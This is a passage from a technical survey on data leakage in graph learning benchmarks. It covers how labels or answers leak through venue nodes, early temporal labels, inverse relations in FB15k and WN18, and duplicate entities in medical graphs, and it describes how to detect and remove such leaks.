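Hong and colleagues also classified the authors in both graphs. Authors link only to papers, which link to venues. The researchers labelled each DBLP author by the fields of the author's publications but did not give the exact rule.

If the label is the field in which an author has published most, the graph still determines it. For example, an author with seven papers at database venues and two at data mining venues is labelled a database researcher. A graph neural network could in principle compute this by first giving each paper the field of its venue, then averaging over the author's papers to get the share in each field. The largest share gives the label. So a label can be readable even when the target node has no label-adjacent neighbour.

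None of the models predicted the authors' fields perfectly. DeepWalk scored 92.7%, GAT 89.1%, HAN 88.4% and R-GCN 87.7%, while the best version of HetSANN, Hong and colleagues' own model, reached 95.6%. Each author's features were the keywords from all their papers, which are also strong clues to the field. Without a run that removes the venues, or a simple count of papers per field to compare against, we can't tell how much of these scores comes from the venues.

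When classifying authors in AMiner, HAN scored 33.2%, not far above the 25% that guessing among four equally common fields would give. Hong and colleagues attribute the low score to the missing venues, but another cause seems at least as likely.

In AMiner, each author's features were five measures of academic standing, such as paper and citation counts, which are weak evidence of whether the author works on databases or computer vision. HAN passes features only between nodes of the same type, so it couldn't use the keywords of the papers connecting authors. R-GCN, which could use them, scored 85.1% without any venues.

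*Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (2019) introduced HAN, which learns how much weight to give each meta-path. For authors in DBLP, it gave the most weight to author–paper–conference–paper–author. The paper presents this as sensible because an author's research area and conferences are "highly correlated". The two are correlated, but if the labels came from the conferences, the labelling created part of that correlation.

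The practice has continued. *HetFS* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labels authors by the venues where they mostly published, using the top three venues in each of four fields, and its graph includes 18 venue nodes. All nine methods compared scored between 86.6% and 93.0%, including PathSim, which only counts paths between nodes and needs no training. Mao and colleagues call the high scores reasonable because authors in the four fields are so distinct. The venue nodes could also explain the scores, and the published results don't show how much each contributes.

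### A controlled test on graphs that change over time

The audit of the Temporal Graph Benchmark by Wang and colleagues is much closer to a controlled experiment. They kept the data, labels and prediction dates the same and changed only the time at which the model received information.

Besides the trade data, the audit covers three datasets with daily labels. They record which music genres people listen to, which Reddit forums they post in and which cryptocurrency tokens they trade. The task is to predict how each user's activity will divide among the genres, forums or tokens. Many methods for this task use a user's past labels as input, so both conditions from the first section matter. The input must not include links from the moment of prediction or later, or labels for a period that has not yet ended.

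Checking the second condition requires knowing what period each label covers. The documentation says it is the week after the label's date. Wang and colleagues tested this with a "label-window probe". For a sample of labels, they calculated each user's shares from a single day's links and compared them with the label, for every day from eight days before the label's date to eight days after. They also counted how many of the labelled users were active on each day. A user with no activity has no shares and so cannot have a label, so all labelled users must be active on the right day.

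The match peaked sharply at one day, five days after the label's date. If the documentation were correct, it would have been about equally good for all seven days of the week. On the Reddit and token data, every labelled user was active on that peak day, and fewer than 75% were active on any other day. The code that generates the labels confirmed the finding. For the music data, the day was slightly misaligned with the calendar, so Wang and colleagues used the later of the two possible end dates.

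A label dated Monday therefore describes the following Saturday. The benchmark gave the model that label right after Monday's prediction, so the model already had Saturday's activity when it predicted Sunday's on Tuesday. Under a correct procedure, the latest label available on Tuesday would describe Monday. The leak therefore turned a six-day-ahead forecast into a one-day-ahead one.

Wang and colleagues fixed this by withholding each label until the day it describes was over, and by withholding links dated at or after the moment of prediction. They did this during training and model selection as well as testing. A model trained with labels that arrive too early learns to rely on them, so removing them only at test time would have mixed the effect of the leak with the effect of training and testing on different inputs, much as in Yu and colleagues' experiment with label nodes.

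The table gives NDCG@10 scores before and after the fix. NDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks a user's most important options near the top of a list of ten.

| Method | What it uses | Music | Reddit | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest label | Past labels | 0.357 → 0.311 | 0.369 → 0.308 | 0.430 → 0.362 |
| Moving average | Past labels | 0.509 → 0.476 | 0.559 → 0.531 | 0.508 → 0.451 |
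| NAVIS, label mode | Past labels | 0.527 → 0.501 | 0.569 → 0.549 | 0.513 → 0.439 |
| NAVIS, link mode | Links | 0.520 → 0.520 | 0.552 → 0.552 | 0.444 → 0.444 |
| Blend of simple statistics | Both | 0.542 → 0.530 | 0.580 → 0.561 | 0.513 → 0.454 |

NAVIS is the best published learned model for this task. Methods that use only past labels lost 3% to 17% of their original score. Repeating the latest label lost the most, 13% to 17%, because it depends entirely on the label that arrived too early. Methods that average over a longer history lost less. Methods that use only links lost nothing, which is good evidence that the early labels caused the losses.

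The trade data leaks links instead of labels, and the simple counter from the first section scores 1.000 on it. After the fix, the counter can use only the previous year's trade and scores 0.855. NAVIS in link mode falls from 0.998 to 0.863. The leak added only about 0.14 to these scores because countries trade with much the same partners from year to year, so forecasts were already good without it. TGN, the graph neural network that barely used the leaked links, had gained about 0.006 from them.

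The number of leaked links is a poor measure of how much a leak inflates scores. On the three daily datasets, the benchmark also included roughly 90 to 110 links from after each prediction date, because it processes links in batches. Removing them changed the scores of two simple counters by at most 0.0002. Those links came from at most a few hours after the prediction date, while the label described a day almost a week later.

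### Changed rankings

The leak in the three daily datasets favoured past labels as input, so it changed conclusions about which methods work. NAVIS had scored higher with past labels than with links on all three, and its designers attributed the weaker results of graph neural networks to how those networks are built and trained. After the fix, NAVIS scores higher with links on all three. On the token data, its score with past labels had been 0.069 higher than with links and is now 0.005 lower. NAVIS also drops from a tie for first to seventh among the eight audited methods on that dataset.

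The blend of simple statistics, whose only fitted parameters are the weights of its parts, ranked first or tied for first on every dataset both before and after the removal. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.59 for the music data, 0.69 for Reddit and 0.46 for tokens.

Wang and colleagues reran only one learned model, NAVIS. They kept the settings that its designers had chosen under the leaky procedure but refitted the blends, which may favour the blends a little. Some of the original NAVIS scores also come from its own paper rather than a new run. These limitations don't affect the simple label methods, which have nothing to retrain and still lost up to 17%.

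Rankings also changed in two older benchmarks, squirrel and chameleon, which are networks of linked Wikipedia pages. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023) reports that both contain many duplicate nodes, some with copies in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by memorizing the copy it was trained on. Removing the duplicates "drastically changes the relative performance of different models". *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) describes the duplicates but still uses the original versions for its main results because they are standard, and it reports scores on the cleaned versions in an appendix. One older method is missing from that appendix because its designers released the data it needs only for the original graphs.

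## Choosing what to delete

When a graph reveals the label, the usual remedy is to delete the label-defining relation and its inverse for every node, in both the training and test sets. Deleting the label-adjacent nodes too gives more protection because it removes links that the designer overlooked, but it also removes fair evidence. Hiding only the test nodes' links is unsafe because the model learns to look up the label in training and can't do so in the test. Deleting every link between a node and its label value is also unsafe, since it left the label readable in a standard dataset of molecules.

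### From the labelling rule to a rebuilt graph

A designer can work through the problem in five steps:

1. Write down the rule that made the labels, precisely enough to run it as a query.
2. List every relation, inverse relation and multi-step path that gives the same answer as the rule.
3. Choose which links or nodes to delete.
4. Rebuild the graph from the original triples, leaving those links or nodes out.
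5. Count the nodes that have no links left, above all among those the model has to classify.

On the small graph from the first section, the rule in step 1 is "a person's label is the node at the tail of their alumniOf link". Step 2 then finds hasAlumnus. A real knowledge graph may also split the fact across several triples, such as the invented (Ana, holdsDegree, Degree 17) and (Degree 17, awardedBy, Yale). A model that follows both links can infer where Ana studied. Relation names don't reliably identify such duplicates, so it helps to compare which pairs of nodes each relation connects, a method from link prediction.

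How long a path to look for depends on how far the models can pass messages. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks*, Thanapalasingam, van Berkel and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiments of Schlichtkrull and colleagues and noted that a two-layer network cannot carry a message further than two steps. They therefore removed everything more than two steps from a labelled node, which cut one graph from 1.67 million nodes to about 247,000 without hurting accuracy. That network cannot use a three-step path to the answer, so such a path is harmless. But a benchmark usually stays in use longer than the models its designer had in mind, so it is safer to search for longer paths than current models can follow.

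Step 4 can go wrong in two ways. First, many graph neural networks add a reversed copy of every link, so a designer who deletes links afterward may leave the copies behind. Thanapalasingam and colleagues warn of this in link prediction. Their training procedure drops random links before the network adds the reversed copies, because otherwise the copies would still carry messages between the nodes that the dropped links connected.

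Anything computed from the graph before deletion can also reveal the label. In one citation graph, the author and institution nodes had no features, so Yu and colleagues generated some with metapath2vec, which learns a vector for each node from walks through the graph. If a designer deletes links after running such a method, the vectors still reflect those links.

As for step 5, the model can use only a person's own features if that person has no links. Dropping such people shifts the benchmark towards well-connected people, so a designer who does this should report how many were dropped. Counting the people with no links in each class is also useful, because if deleting the label-revealing nodes removes more links from one class than another, having few links becomes a clue to the label.

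### Five deletions on the small graph

The table compares five deletions on the small graph, which starts with seven nodes and nine links. Each of the last three deletions includes the one in the row above it.

| Deletion | Left over | What it blocks | What still gives the label away | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's links to Yale, in both directions | 7 nodes, 7 links | The lookup for Ana | The club; Ben's label stays readable in training | The model learns a rule that fails in the test |
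| alumniOf, for everyone | 7 nodes, 7 links | The lookup through alumniOf | hasAlumnus and the club | None |
| hasAlumnus too | 7 nodes, 5 links | The lookup in both directions | The club, and in a real graph any other links to the university | Duke has no links left |
| Yale and Duke too | 5 nodes, 4 links | Every path through a university | The club | The model can't see where Yale is |
| The Yale Rowing Club too | 4 nodes, 3 links | The club as a proxy | Nothing | Ana and Ben look the same |

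Duke's isolation in the third row is harmless because the model doesn't have to classify Duke. The loss in the fourth row is more serious. With Yale in the graph, a model could use the fact that Ana's hospital and Yale are both in New Haven. Once Yale is deleted, the class "Yale" is only a number in a column of labels. The model can still learn that people who work in New Haven tend to belong to that class, but only from labelled people who work there.

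In the last row, Ana and Ben each have a single link, to the same hospital. A model that has learned from this link that Ben is a Duke graduate will predict the same for Ana. The deletion has removed every clue that separates the two people, so a low score would not measure a model's ability to infer. In a real graph, a designer can check for this problem by searching for nodes with identical inputs and different labels, since no model can get all of them right.

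For most benchmarks, the choice is between the third and fourth rows. Deleting the two relations is enough if the designer can list every link that restates the label. If such links could be anywhere, it is better to delete the nodes, as Abboud and Ceylan did with the university nodes in their graph. Whether to delete proxies as well depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Four standard datasets

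Deleting the relations that supplied the labels is standard practice in four datasets that researchers have long used for node classification on knowledge graphs. AIFB describes the staff, research groups and publications of a research institute. MUTAG holds molecules, BGS holds rock data from the British Geological Survey, and AM holds artefacts from the Amsterdam Museum. After deleting these relations, Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the accuracy of their network, R-GCN, with that of three older methods.

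| | AIFB | MUTAG | BGS | AM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations removed | employs, affiliation | isMutagenic | hasLithogenesis | objectCategory, material |
| Labelled nodes | 176 | 340 | 146 | 1,000 |
| Classes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Test nodes (inferred from the scores) | 36 | 68 | 29 | 198 |
| Link counts | 55.6 | 77.9 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| WL | 80.6 | 80.9 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| RDF2Vec | 88.9 | 67.2 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
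| R-GCN | 95.8 | 73.2 | 83.1 | 89.3 |

The simplest method counts a node's incoming and outgoing links for each relation and gives those counts to a classifier. WL counts the patterns of nodes and links around each node, and RDF2Vec learns node vectors from walks through the graph.

In AM, the second relation, material, does not look like an inverse of the first. Schlichtkrull and colleagues list it among the relations used to create the labels, but judging by its name it could equally be a proxy, since an object's material is a good clue to what kind of object it is.

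They kept the nodes at the other end of the deleted relations, so in AIFB, where the label is presumably a person's research group, a model could still use any other relation between people and groups. They report no scores with the removed relations left in, so the size of the original leak is unknown. The best scores on the other three datasets are 81% to 89%, so the remaining relations are unlikely to reveal every label. The 95.8% on AIFB could mean that the task is easy or that a strong clue to the label remains.

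#### How deleting too much revealed the label

MUTAG shows the risk of deleting links by their endpoints instead of by their relation. Its molecules have several yes-or-no properties, which the graph stores as links to the values "true" and "false". The label, isMutagenic, is one of these properties. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report in an appendix that two earlier papers cleaned the data by deleting every link between each molecule and its label value, including links for other properties.

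In a hypothetical molecule, isMutagenic and property A are true and property B is false. Because the label value is "true", the cleaning deletes the links for both isMutagenic and property A, leaving only the link from property B to "false". After cleaning, no mutagenic molecule has a link to "true", and no other molecule has a link to "false". A model can therefore classify any molecule that still has a yes-or-no link by reversing that link's value.

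Schlichtkrull and colleagues deleted only the isMutagenic links. Deleting the nodes they point to, "true" and "false", would have been a poor choice because the molecules would have lost all their other yes-or-no properties. Node deletion works much better for a university, which appears in the graph largely because people attended it, than for a value that many unrelated relations share.

#### What 36 people can show

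The table's test set size is worked out from the AIFB scores of the three older methods, which correspond to exactly 20, 29 and 32 people out of 36. R-GCN's 95.8% is an average of 34.5 people over ten runs, so it leads RDF2Vec by 2.5 people.

For a model with true accuracy $a$ and a test set of $n$ randomly chosen people, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

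With $a = 0.9$ and $n = 36$, the standard error is 5 points, so the measured score will usually fall within about 10 points of the true one. That range is wider than the gap between R-GCN and RDF2Vec. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give a much smaller standard error of 0.62 points for R-GCN, but it reflects only the variation between training runs, and all ten runs used the same 36 people.

Comparing two methods on the same people is more sensitive, but still not sensitive enough. If R-GCN got three people right that RDF2Vec got wrong, and the reverse never happened, the difference could still be chance. When two equally good methods disagree about three people, one of them would get all three right a quarter of the time.

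Thanapalasingam and colleagues reproduced the result on AIFB, reaching 95.6% accuracy. This confirms that the original result was not due to a programming error, but because they used the same split, it adds no evidence about how well the network classifies other people. Their smaller version of the network, with 8% of the parameters, scored 89.2%, which amounts to about 2.3 fewer people classified correctly.

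A test set this small is also little help in checking whether a deletion worked. If a leftover clue led to correct predictions for two more people, the score would rise by 5.6 points, and nobody could distinguish that from luck.

*kgbench* (2021), a later collection of node classification datasets, was a response to this lack of precision. Each of its test and validation sets has at least 1,000 items, and some have more than 10,000. At 90% accuracy, the usual range shrinks from about 10 points either side to 1.9 with 1,000 items and 0.6 with 10,000. The collection includes an extended version of AM. According to *kgbench data*, the page that distributes the datasets, users should run on the test data only once per project.

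*kgbench* also includes the original source data and the code that turned it into a benchmark, so anyone can compare the two versions of the graph and see which relations are missing, without relying on a paper's summary. The dataset that combines part of DBLP with Wikidata information about authors deserves a particularly close look, because a second source can reintroduce a deleted fact under another name.

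### Why hiding only the test links fails

Hiding Ana's university but leaving Ben's links alone is not enough, even though only Ana is in the test. The model can no longer look up her answer, but it still learns the same lookup in training because Ben and all the other training people keep their links.

As the previous section showed, such a lookup leaves almost no error for the model to learn anything else from. In the test, the university links are absent, so the model has to rely on links to employers, towns and clubs, whose weights stopped growing early in training. If Ana had only one of these links, even a small weight could be enough to predict her label correctly. When several links suggest different labels, the prediction depends on their relative weights, which training did little to correct because so little error remained.

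The label-node experiment by Yu and colleagues in the previous section had this form, and it did more damage than the fall in test accuracy shows. Macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the 40 subject areas with equal weight, fell 27%, from 0.527 to 0.384, while accuracy fell 7%. This suggests that the model did particularly badly on the smaller subject areas.

Unlike an ordinary leak, which makes models look better than they are, this failure makes them look worse. It is also easier to spot. The network's accuracy was 10.5 points higher on training papers than on validation papers without the label nodes, and 28 points higher with them. In a benchmark with an ordinary leak, training and validation accuracy would both be high.

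Researchers can spot a model's reliance on the lookup only if they hide the validation nodes' links as well. If those nodes keep their links, the validation score will be as inflated as the training score, and a researcher will choose the settings that make the best use of the lookup.

### When other nodes' labels are fair inputs

Deleting the label links for everyone also removes information that a model could reasonably use. Someone filling gaps in a knowledge graph already knows where most people studied, and could reasonably predict Ana's university from those of her colleagues. Yu and colleagues' fix, which randomly splits the training papers, makes this possible without giving the model the label it has to predict.

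In each training round, the model predicts the labels of half the labelled papers from the other half, which are linked to their labels. In the test, all the training papers are linked to their labels and the test papers are not, which matches the setup in training.

A label can still return to its node by a longer route after the direct link between them is removed. Suppose Yale and Duke have been removed from the small graph and a model passes known labels along the links by averaging. Ben's only neighbour is Elm Hospital, whose neighbours are Ana, Ben and New Haven. After one step, the hospital has a value of one third for "Duke", all of it from Ben. After the second step, that third returns to Ben. A model that trains on Ben will therefore learn to rely on a signal that is just his own label.

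The remedy is to leave Ben's label out of the input whenever the model has to predict it. *Graph Attention MLP with Reliable Label Utilization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) describes another method, UniMP, that does something similar. It adds the known labels to the nodes' features and hides a random selection of training nodes in each round to prevent leakage.

#### A venue benchmark without venue nodes

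Known labels are especially useful in ogbn-mag, a widely used benchmark in which a model predicts which of 349 journals and conferences a paper appeared in. *4DBInfer* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) describes a graph with nodes for papers, authors, institutions and fields of study, and links for citations, authorship, affiliation and topics. The graph has venue labels but no venue nodes, so no path leads from a paper to its venue. In the DBLP graph from the previous section, by contrast, every paper was one step from its venue.

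The scores fit this description. A network that used only a paper's own features got 26.9% right, and the best graph neural network that Wang, Gan and colleagues tested got 51.6%. Guessing among 349 equally common venues would score 0.3%, so authors, topics and citations evidently help a lot in predicting a paper's venue, but nothing available comes close to a perfect lookup.

Yu and colleagues applied their method to ogbn-mag by adding a node for every label, which here is a venue, in effect restoring the nodes that the designers had left out. Accuracy rose from 41.9% to 47.1% for one standard graph neural network and from 49.0% to 52.8% for another, compared with a gain of only about half a point on the subject-area task. Adding these nodes is legitimate because test papers have no link to them and receive venue information only through other papers. If a test paper cites three papers from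 one conference, for example, that conference's node is two steps away. This suggests the test paper's venue but doesn't determine it, because only about 30% of the citations in ogbn-mag connect papers from the same venue.

Wang, Gan and colleagues similarly state that using a paper's own venue to predict that venue is leakage, but that a model may use the venues of connected papers. Whether a label is known still depends on what use the test is meant to simulate. In ogbn-mag the test papers are more recent than the training papers, so the benchmark represents predicting the venues of new papers when those of older papers are known. If the test papers were older, the same input would give the model venues from the future, which would be fair for filling gaps in an archive but not for forecasting.

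The same distinction applies to information that arrives with a label. In another task from Wang, Gan and colleagues, a model predicts how many stars a customer will give a book. They exclude the text of the customer's review of that book, because people usually write the review when they choose the rating. The customer's earlier reviews and other people's reviews of the same book are fair inputs.

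## Removing the answer when the task is to predict a link

In link prediction, a designer can hide the answer only by removing the target link and any other link that restates it. The nodes at both ends of the target link have to stay. To complete (Ana, alumniOf, ?), a model scores every node in the graph and ranks them, so the correct answer, Yale, has to be in the graph. Ana has to stay too, since the question is about her.

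FB15k and WN18, for years the two standard benchmarks for link prediction, exclude only the target links. On both datasets, a rule that just reverses known facts scored about as well as the best trained models. On the repaired versions, the best models' scores roughly halved.

### A rule that only reverses facts

FB15k is a sample of Freebase, a large public knowledge graph that has shut down. It has 14,951 nodes, 1,345 relations and 592,213 triples. WN18 comes from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and has 40,943 nodes and 18 relations. The triples in both are split randomly into training, validation and test sets.

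Many Freebase relations come in pairs, such as film/directed_by and director/film, and Freebase stored each new fact in both directions. A random split assigns the two directions independently. About 82% of FB15k's triples are in the training set, so if a test triple has an inverse in the dataset, there is roughly an 82% chance that the model sees that inverse in training.

Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen pointed out the problem in 2015, but researchers kept using both datasets. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, suggest that this was because nobody had measured how serious the problem was. They measured it with a simple rule based on inverse relations. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, later built a similar rule that searches for pairs of relations in which more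 than 80% of the links in one are reversed links from the other. To complete (Ana, alumniOf, ?), it looks for a training triple of the form (?, hasAlumnus, Ana) and returns the node at its head.

| | FB15k | WN18 |
|---|---|---|
| Test triples whose inverse is in training | 70.3% | 93.2% |
| Reversal rule, right answer ranked first | 71.6% | 96.4% |
| Best trained model, right answer ranked first | 73.8% | 94.6% |

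These scores, like the other knowledge graph scores in this section, ignore any other correct answers that the model ranks above the one in the test triple. If Ana had two universities and the test triple contained one of them, ranking the other first would not lower the model's score.

A trained model can learn the same rule. TransE, one of the models in the WIKIALUMNI experiments, gives every node and relation a vector and scores a triple by how close the head plus the relation comes to the tail:

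$$f(h,r,t) = -\lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \rVert$$

In TransE, if the vector for hasAlumnus is the negative of the vector for alumniOf, then (Yale, hasAlumnus, Ana) and (Ana, alumniOf, Yale) always get the same score, so training on one teaches the model the other. TransE has more trouble with symmetric relations, such as WordNet's verb_group, which links "begin" and "start" in both directions. To fit both directions exactly, the relation's vector would have to equal its own negative, which makes it zero, and the two words would need the same vector. How much a model gains from a leak therefore depends partly on its scoring formula.

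These inverse links are leakage by the availability test from the first section. Akrami and colleagues argue that in practice nobody would need to predict one direction of a link when the other was already there, because Freebase added both directions at once.

### What the repairs changed

Toutanova and Chen released a repaired dataset, FB15k-237, which keeps only one relation from each inverse pair. It has 237 relations, down from 1,345. Dropping one relation from every pair could at most have halved the total, so they must have dropped many others too. The number of triples fell from 592,213 to about 310,000.

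Dettmers and colleagues ran their rule on several other benchmarks and repaired WN18 as WN18RR, which has 93,003 triples. Fourteen of WN18's 18 relations form seven inverse pairs. Dropping one relation from each pair leaves 11, the number in WN18RR, which suggests that WN18's three symmetric relations are still there. If so, a test triple such as (begin, verb_group, start) can still have its reverse, (start, verb_group, begin), in the training set.

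The table shows scores Akrami and colleagues report before and after the repairs. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of the points for each question, which are 1 if the right node ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/10 if tenth, and so on. Hits@10 is the share of questions for which the right node ranks in the top ten.

| Method | Datasets | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | FB15k → FB15k-237 | MRR | 0.79 | 0.355 |
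| AMIE | FB15k → FB15k-237 | MRR | 0.797 | 0.308 |
| ComplEx | FB15k → FB15k-237 | Hits@10 | 83.2% | 42.3% |
| TransE | FB15k → FB15k-237 | Hits@10 | 62.4% | 47.5% |
| RotatE | WN18 → WN18RR | MRR | 0.95 | 0.476 |
| AMIE | WN18 → WN18RR | MRR | 0.94 | 0.357 |

AMIE searches the graph for if-then rules, such as "people are usually citizens of the country their parents are citizens of", while the other methods learn vectors. ComplEx, a successor to TransE, beat TransE by 20.8 points on FB15k but trailed it by 5.2 on FB15k-237. Akrami and colleagues found that many other successors also scored far better than TransE on the leaky data but about the same or worse on the repaired data. The apparent progress over several years had come largely from better ways of learning inverses.

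The drop in scores from FB15k to FB15k-237 probably overstates the effect of the leak. Akrami and colleagues report that ConvE, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced, has an MRR of 0.734 on the part of FB15k with redundant copies and 0.454 on the part without. Dettmers and colleagues report 0.32 on FB15k-237. If leaked answers were the only difference between the datasets, the last two scores should be close. FB15k-237 also has far fewer training links and a different mix of relations, which may make it harder regardless of leakage.

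Both repaired datasets are still standard, and *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) describes them as widely used testbeds. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) points out another weakness of the usual link-prediction benchmarks. A few nodes appear in far more test facts than the others, so a model can score well by getting those nodes right, even if it does poorly on the rest.

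### Testing relations for overlap

Akrami and colleagues find redundant relations by comparing the pairs of nodes that each relation connects. Let $T_r$ be the set of (head, tail) pairs for relation $r$. Two relations are near-duplicates if

$$\frac{|T_{r_1} \cap T_{r_2}|}{|T_{r_1}|} > \theta_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|T_{r_1} \cap T_{r_2}|}{|T_{r_2}|} > \theta_2$$

where both thresholds were 0.8 for FB15k. To find near-inverses, one swaps heads and tails in $T_{r_2}$ before comparing. Suppose, for example, that alumniOf has 100 links and hasAlumnus has 90, and that 85 of them state the same facts in opposite directions. The two fractions are 85/100 = 0.85 and 85/90 = 0.94. Both exceed 0.8, so the relations count as near-inverses.

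FB15k, for example, has two relations for the positions of American football players. One gives a player's position over his whole career, and the other gives his position on a particular team. Most players never change position, so the relations overlap by 0.87 and 0.97. The second relation is an artefact of how Freebase stored facts with more than two parts. A roster entry linked a player, a team and a position through an intermediate node, and Freebase also added direct links that skipped that node. Of the 84 near-duplicate pairs that Akrami and colleagues found in FB15k, 80 include at least one relation made of these direct links.

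Requiring both fractions to be high can miss a small relation that implies a larger one. Suppose a graph has 50 ceoOf links and 10,000 worksFor links, and every chief executive also has a worksFor link to the same company. The overlaps are 1.0 and 0.005, so the test does not flag the pair, but a model can infer a chief executive's hidden worksFor link from the ceoOf link. A designer can catch such cases by checking each fraction separately.

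A fixed overlap threshold can miss a large leak, as the widely used benchmark YAGO3-10 shows. Dettmers and colleagues recommended it as a replacement for the flawed datasets after checking it for inverse relations. Akrami and colleagues then found that two relations running in the same direction, isAffiliatedTo and playsFor, made up 65% of its training triples and were largely copies of each other. The training set contained duplicates of 2,561 of the 5,000 test triples. RotatE's MRR was 0.612 on those two relations and 0.304 on the rest. The two relations' overlaps are 0.75 and 0.87, so a test that requires both to exceed 0.8 would not flag the pair. It is safer to sort all relation pairs by overlap and inspect the top of the list.

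#### Relations that connect everything to everything

Some links are easy to predict even though no other link restates them. FB15k records the months for which a travel destination has climate data, and every destination has data for every month. Akrami and colleagues call this a Cartesian product relation, because it connects every head to every tail. They flag a relation if

$$\frac{|T_r|}{|H_r| \times |O_r|} > 0.8$$

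where $H_r$ is the set of its heads and $O_r$ the set of its tails. With ten cities and twelve months there are 120 possible links. If the graph has 114 of them, the ratio is 0.95, and guessing that the other six are also true is a good bet.

This test flagged 142 of FB15k's 1,345 relations. On nine of them, a rule that fills in all the missing combinations ranked the right answer in the top ten 98.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for TransE. Some of these relations remain in FB15k-237, where TransE has an MRR of 0.98 on the climate relation.

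Whether this is leakage is debatable. A person completing a graph would also have the other eleven months, so the evidence is legitimate. But the question is so easy that it is hardly worth asking, and averaging it with harder questions makes a model look better at those than it is. Reporting these relations separately would fix that.

### Redundant links in medical graphs

Researchers now look for new uses for existing drugs by predicting links in graphs that combine data about drugs, genes and diseases. In *KGATE*, Loire, Brière and colleagues (2026) describe a software library of the same name that applies all the overlap tests above with a default threshold of 80%. It then splits the data and removes the redundant counterparts of every validation or test triple from training. For a Cartesian product relation, it keeps all links of a given head (or tail) in the same split, so that a model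 can't predict a city's link to March from its links to the other eleven months. Of the five other libraries that Loire and colleagues compare on this feature, two check only for full duplicates and three don't check at all.

Whereas FB15k-237 omits one relation from each pair entirely, KGATE keeps both and removes only the copies of held-out links. This preserves more data but leaves the remaining training links in redundant pairs. A model may then learn to rely on a copy that the test links lack, as happened with the label nodes in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Training the same models with one relation from each pair deleted would show whether this matters.

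*Benchmarking the impact of data leakage* (Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure on ShepherdKG, a rare-disease graph with more than five million triples. The overlap tests flagged no relations, but a routine preparation step caused a leak. Protein interactions have no direction, but most link-prediction models need one, so the researchers added a reversed copy of each interaction under a new relation name. They did the same for links between similar drugs and between similar diseases. They then compared an ordinary random split with one that removed the copies of held-out links from training. The table gives the MRR over all relations for some of the models that learn a separate vector for each node.

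| Model | Random split | Copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| ANALOGY | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| HolE | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| TransE | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Without the leak, ComplEx drops from first place to fourth, and RESCAL takes the lead. The effect is much larger for links between diseases than in the overall averages. On these links, ComplEx and ANALOGY reached an MRR of up to 0.6 with the leak and fell below 0.1 without it. A researcher who looked only at the first column might have trusted these models to find related diseases, even though they could barely do so.

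Removing the leak changed the overall scores of the three graph neural networks in the study by at most 0.006, and the best of them scored 0.46 without it. One network's MRR on the redundant relations was lower with the copies present (0.17) than without them (0.24). This network averages over a node's neighbours, and Brière and colleagues suggest that the extra links diluted the useful ones.

#### One drug under two names

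Overlap tests are reliable only if each entity has a single node. DRKG, a drug-repurposing graph with 97,238 nodes and 5.9 million triples, doesn't meet this condition because it merges six databases and data from the literature. If a drug appears under two identifiers, a designer can hide a link at one node and leave the same link visible at the other. An overlap test would miss the copy because the two links join different pairs of nodes.

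Madeddu, De Carlo and colleagues (2025), in *VITAGRAPH*, looked for these copies by splitting DRKG into training, validation and test sets and searching for test links that also appeared in training, including in reverse. They repeated the search after giving synonymous relations a common name, and also after merging identifiers for the same drug, gene or disease. They found leakage between training and test for 65.5% of links between proteins and 18.7% of links in the drug-repurposing task, which here means predicting links between drugs and genes. Links between drugs and side effects did not leak, because they all came from a single database.

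These percentages don't measure how much the leakage raised scores. On protein links, one graph neural network's MRR rose from 0.157 on DRKG to 0.280 on a cleaned version, while another's fell from 0.245 to 0.150. The reported spreads are as large as 0.26, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect. Madeddu and colleagues say a fair comparison with the original graph is not possible.

### When a model can see the link it is predicting

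Even a graph without redundant relations can leak the answer if a graph neural network receives the target link as part of its input. Links only carry messages in node classification, but in link prediction each training link is also an answer that the model has to learn. In *Pitfalls in Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of using the same link for both purposes.

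Take two nodes, $u$ and $v$, whose only link is to each other. Suppose a network averages each node's vector with those of its neighbours and predicts a link when the two results are similar. With the link in the input, both averages are

$$\frac{\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}}{2}$$

The results are identical whatever the nodes represent, so the network can predict this link perfectly without learning anything about them. Zhu and colleagues call this overfitting. In a realistic test the target link is absent, so the two results are $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and the rule the network learned no longer works. They call this mismatch a distribution shift. Leaving the test links in as well makes the rule work again and inflates the score, which is test leakage.

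Nodes with few links are affected most. The averaging network gives each of a node's $d$ neighbours a weight of $1/(d+1)$, so the neighbour at the other end of the target link supplies half the average for a node with one link, but less than 5% for a node with 20. Zhu and colleagues also prove, for an untrained network and under simplifying assumptions, that removing a link changes the influence of other nodes more for a low-degree node than for a high-degree one.

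The obvious remedy, hiding every training link while the model predicts it, can leave some nodes with no neighbours, because networks usually train on batches of many links that also carry messages for one another. Zhu and colleagues' method, SpotTarget, hides a training link only if at least one of the nodes it connects has few links, with a cut-off of 10 or 20. At test time it hides all the target links.

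They tested it on a sparse graph of Amazon search queries and matching products, where nodes have 1.4 links on average, and on denser graphs, including a citation network with an average of 21. The table gives MRR.

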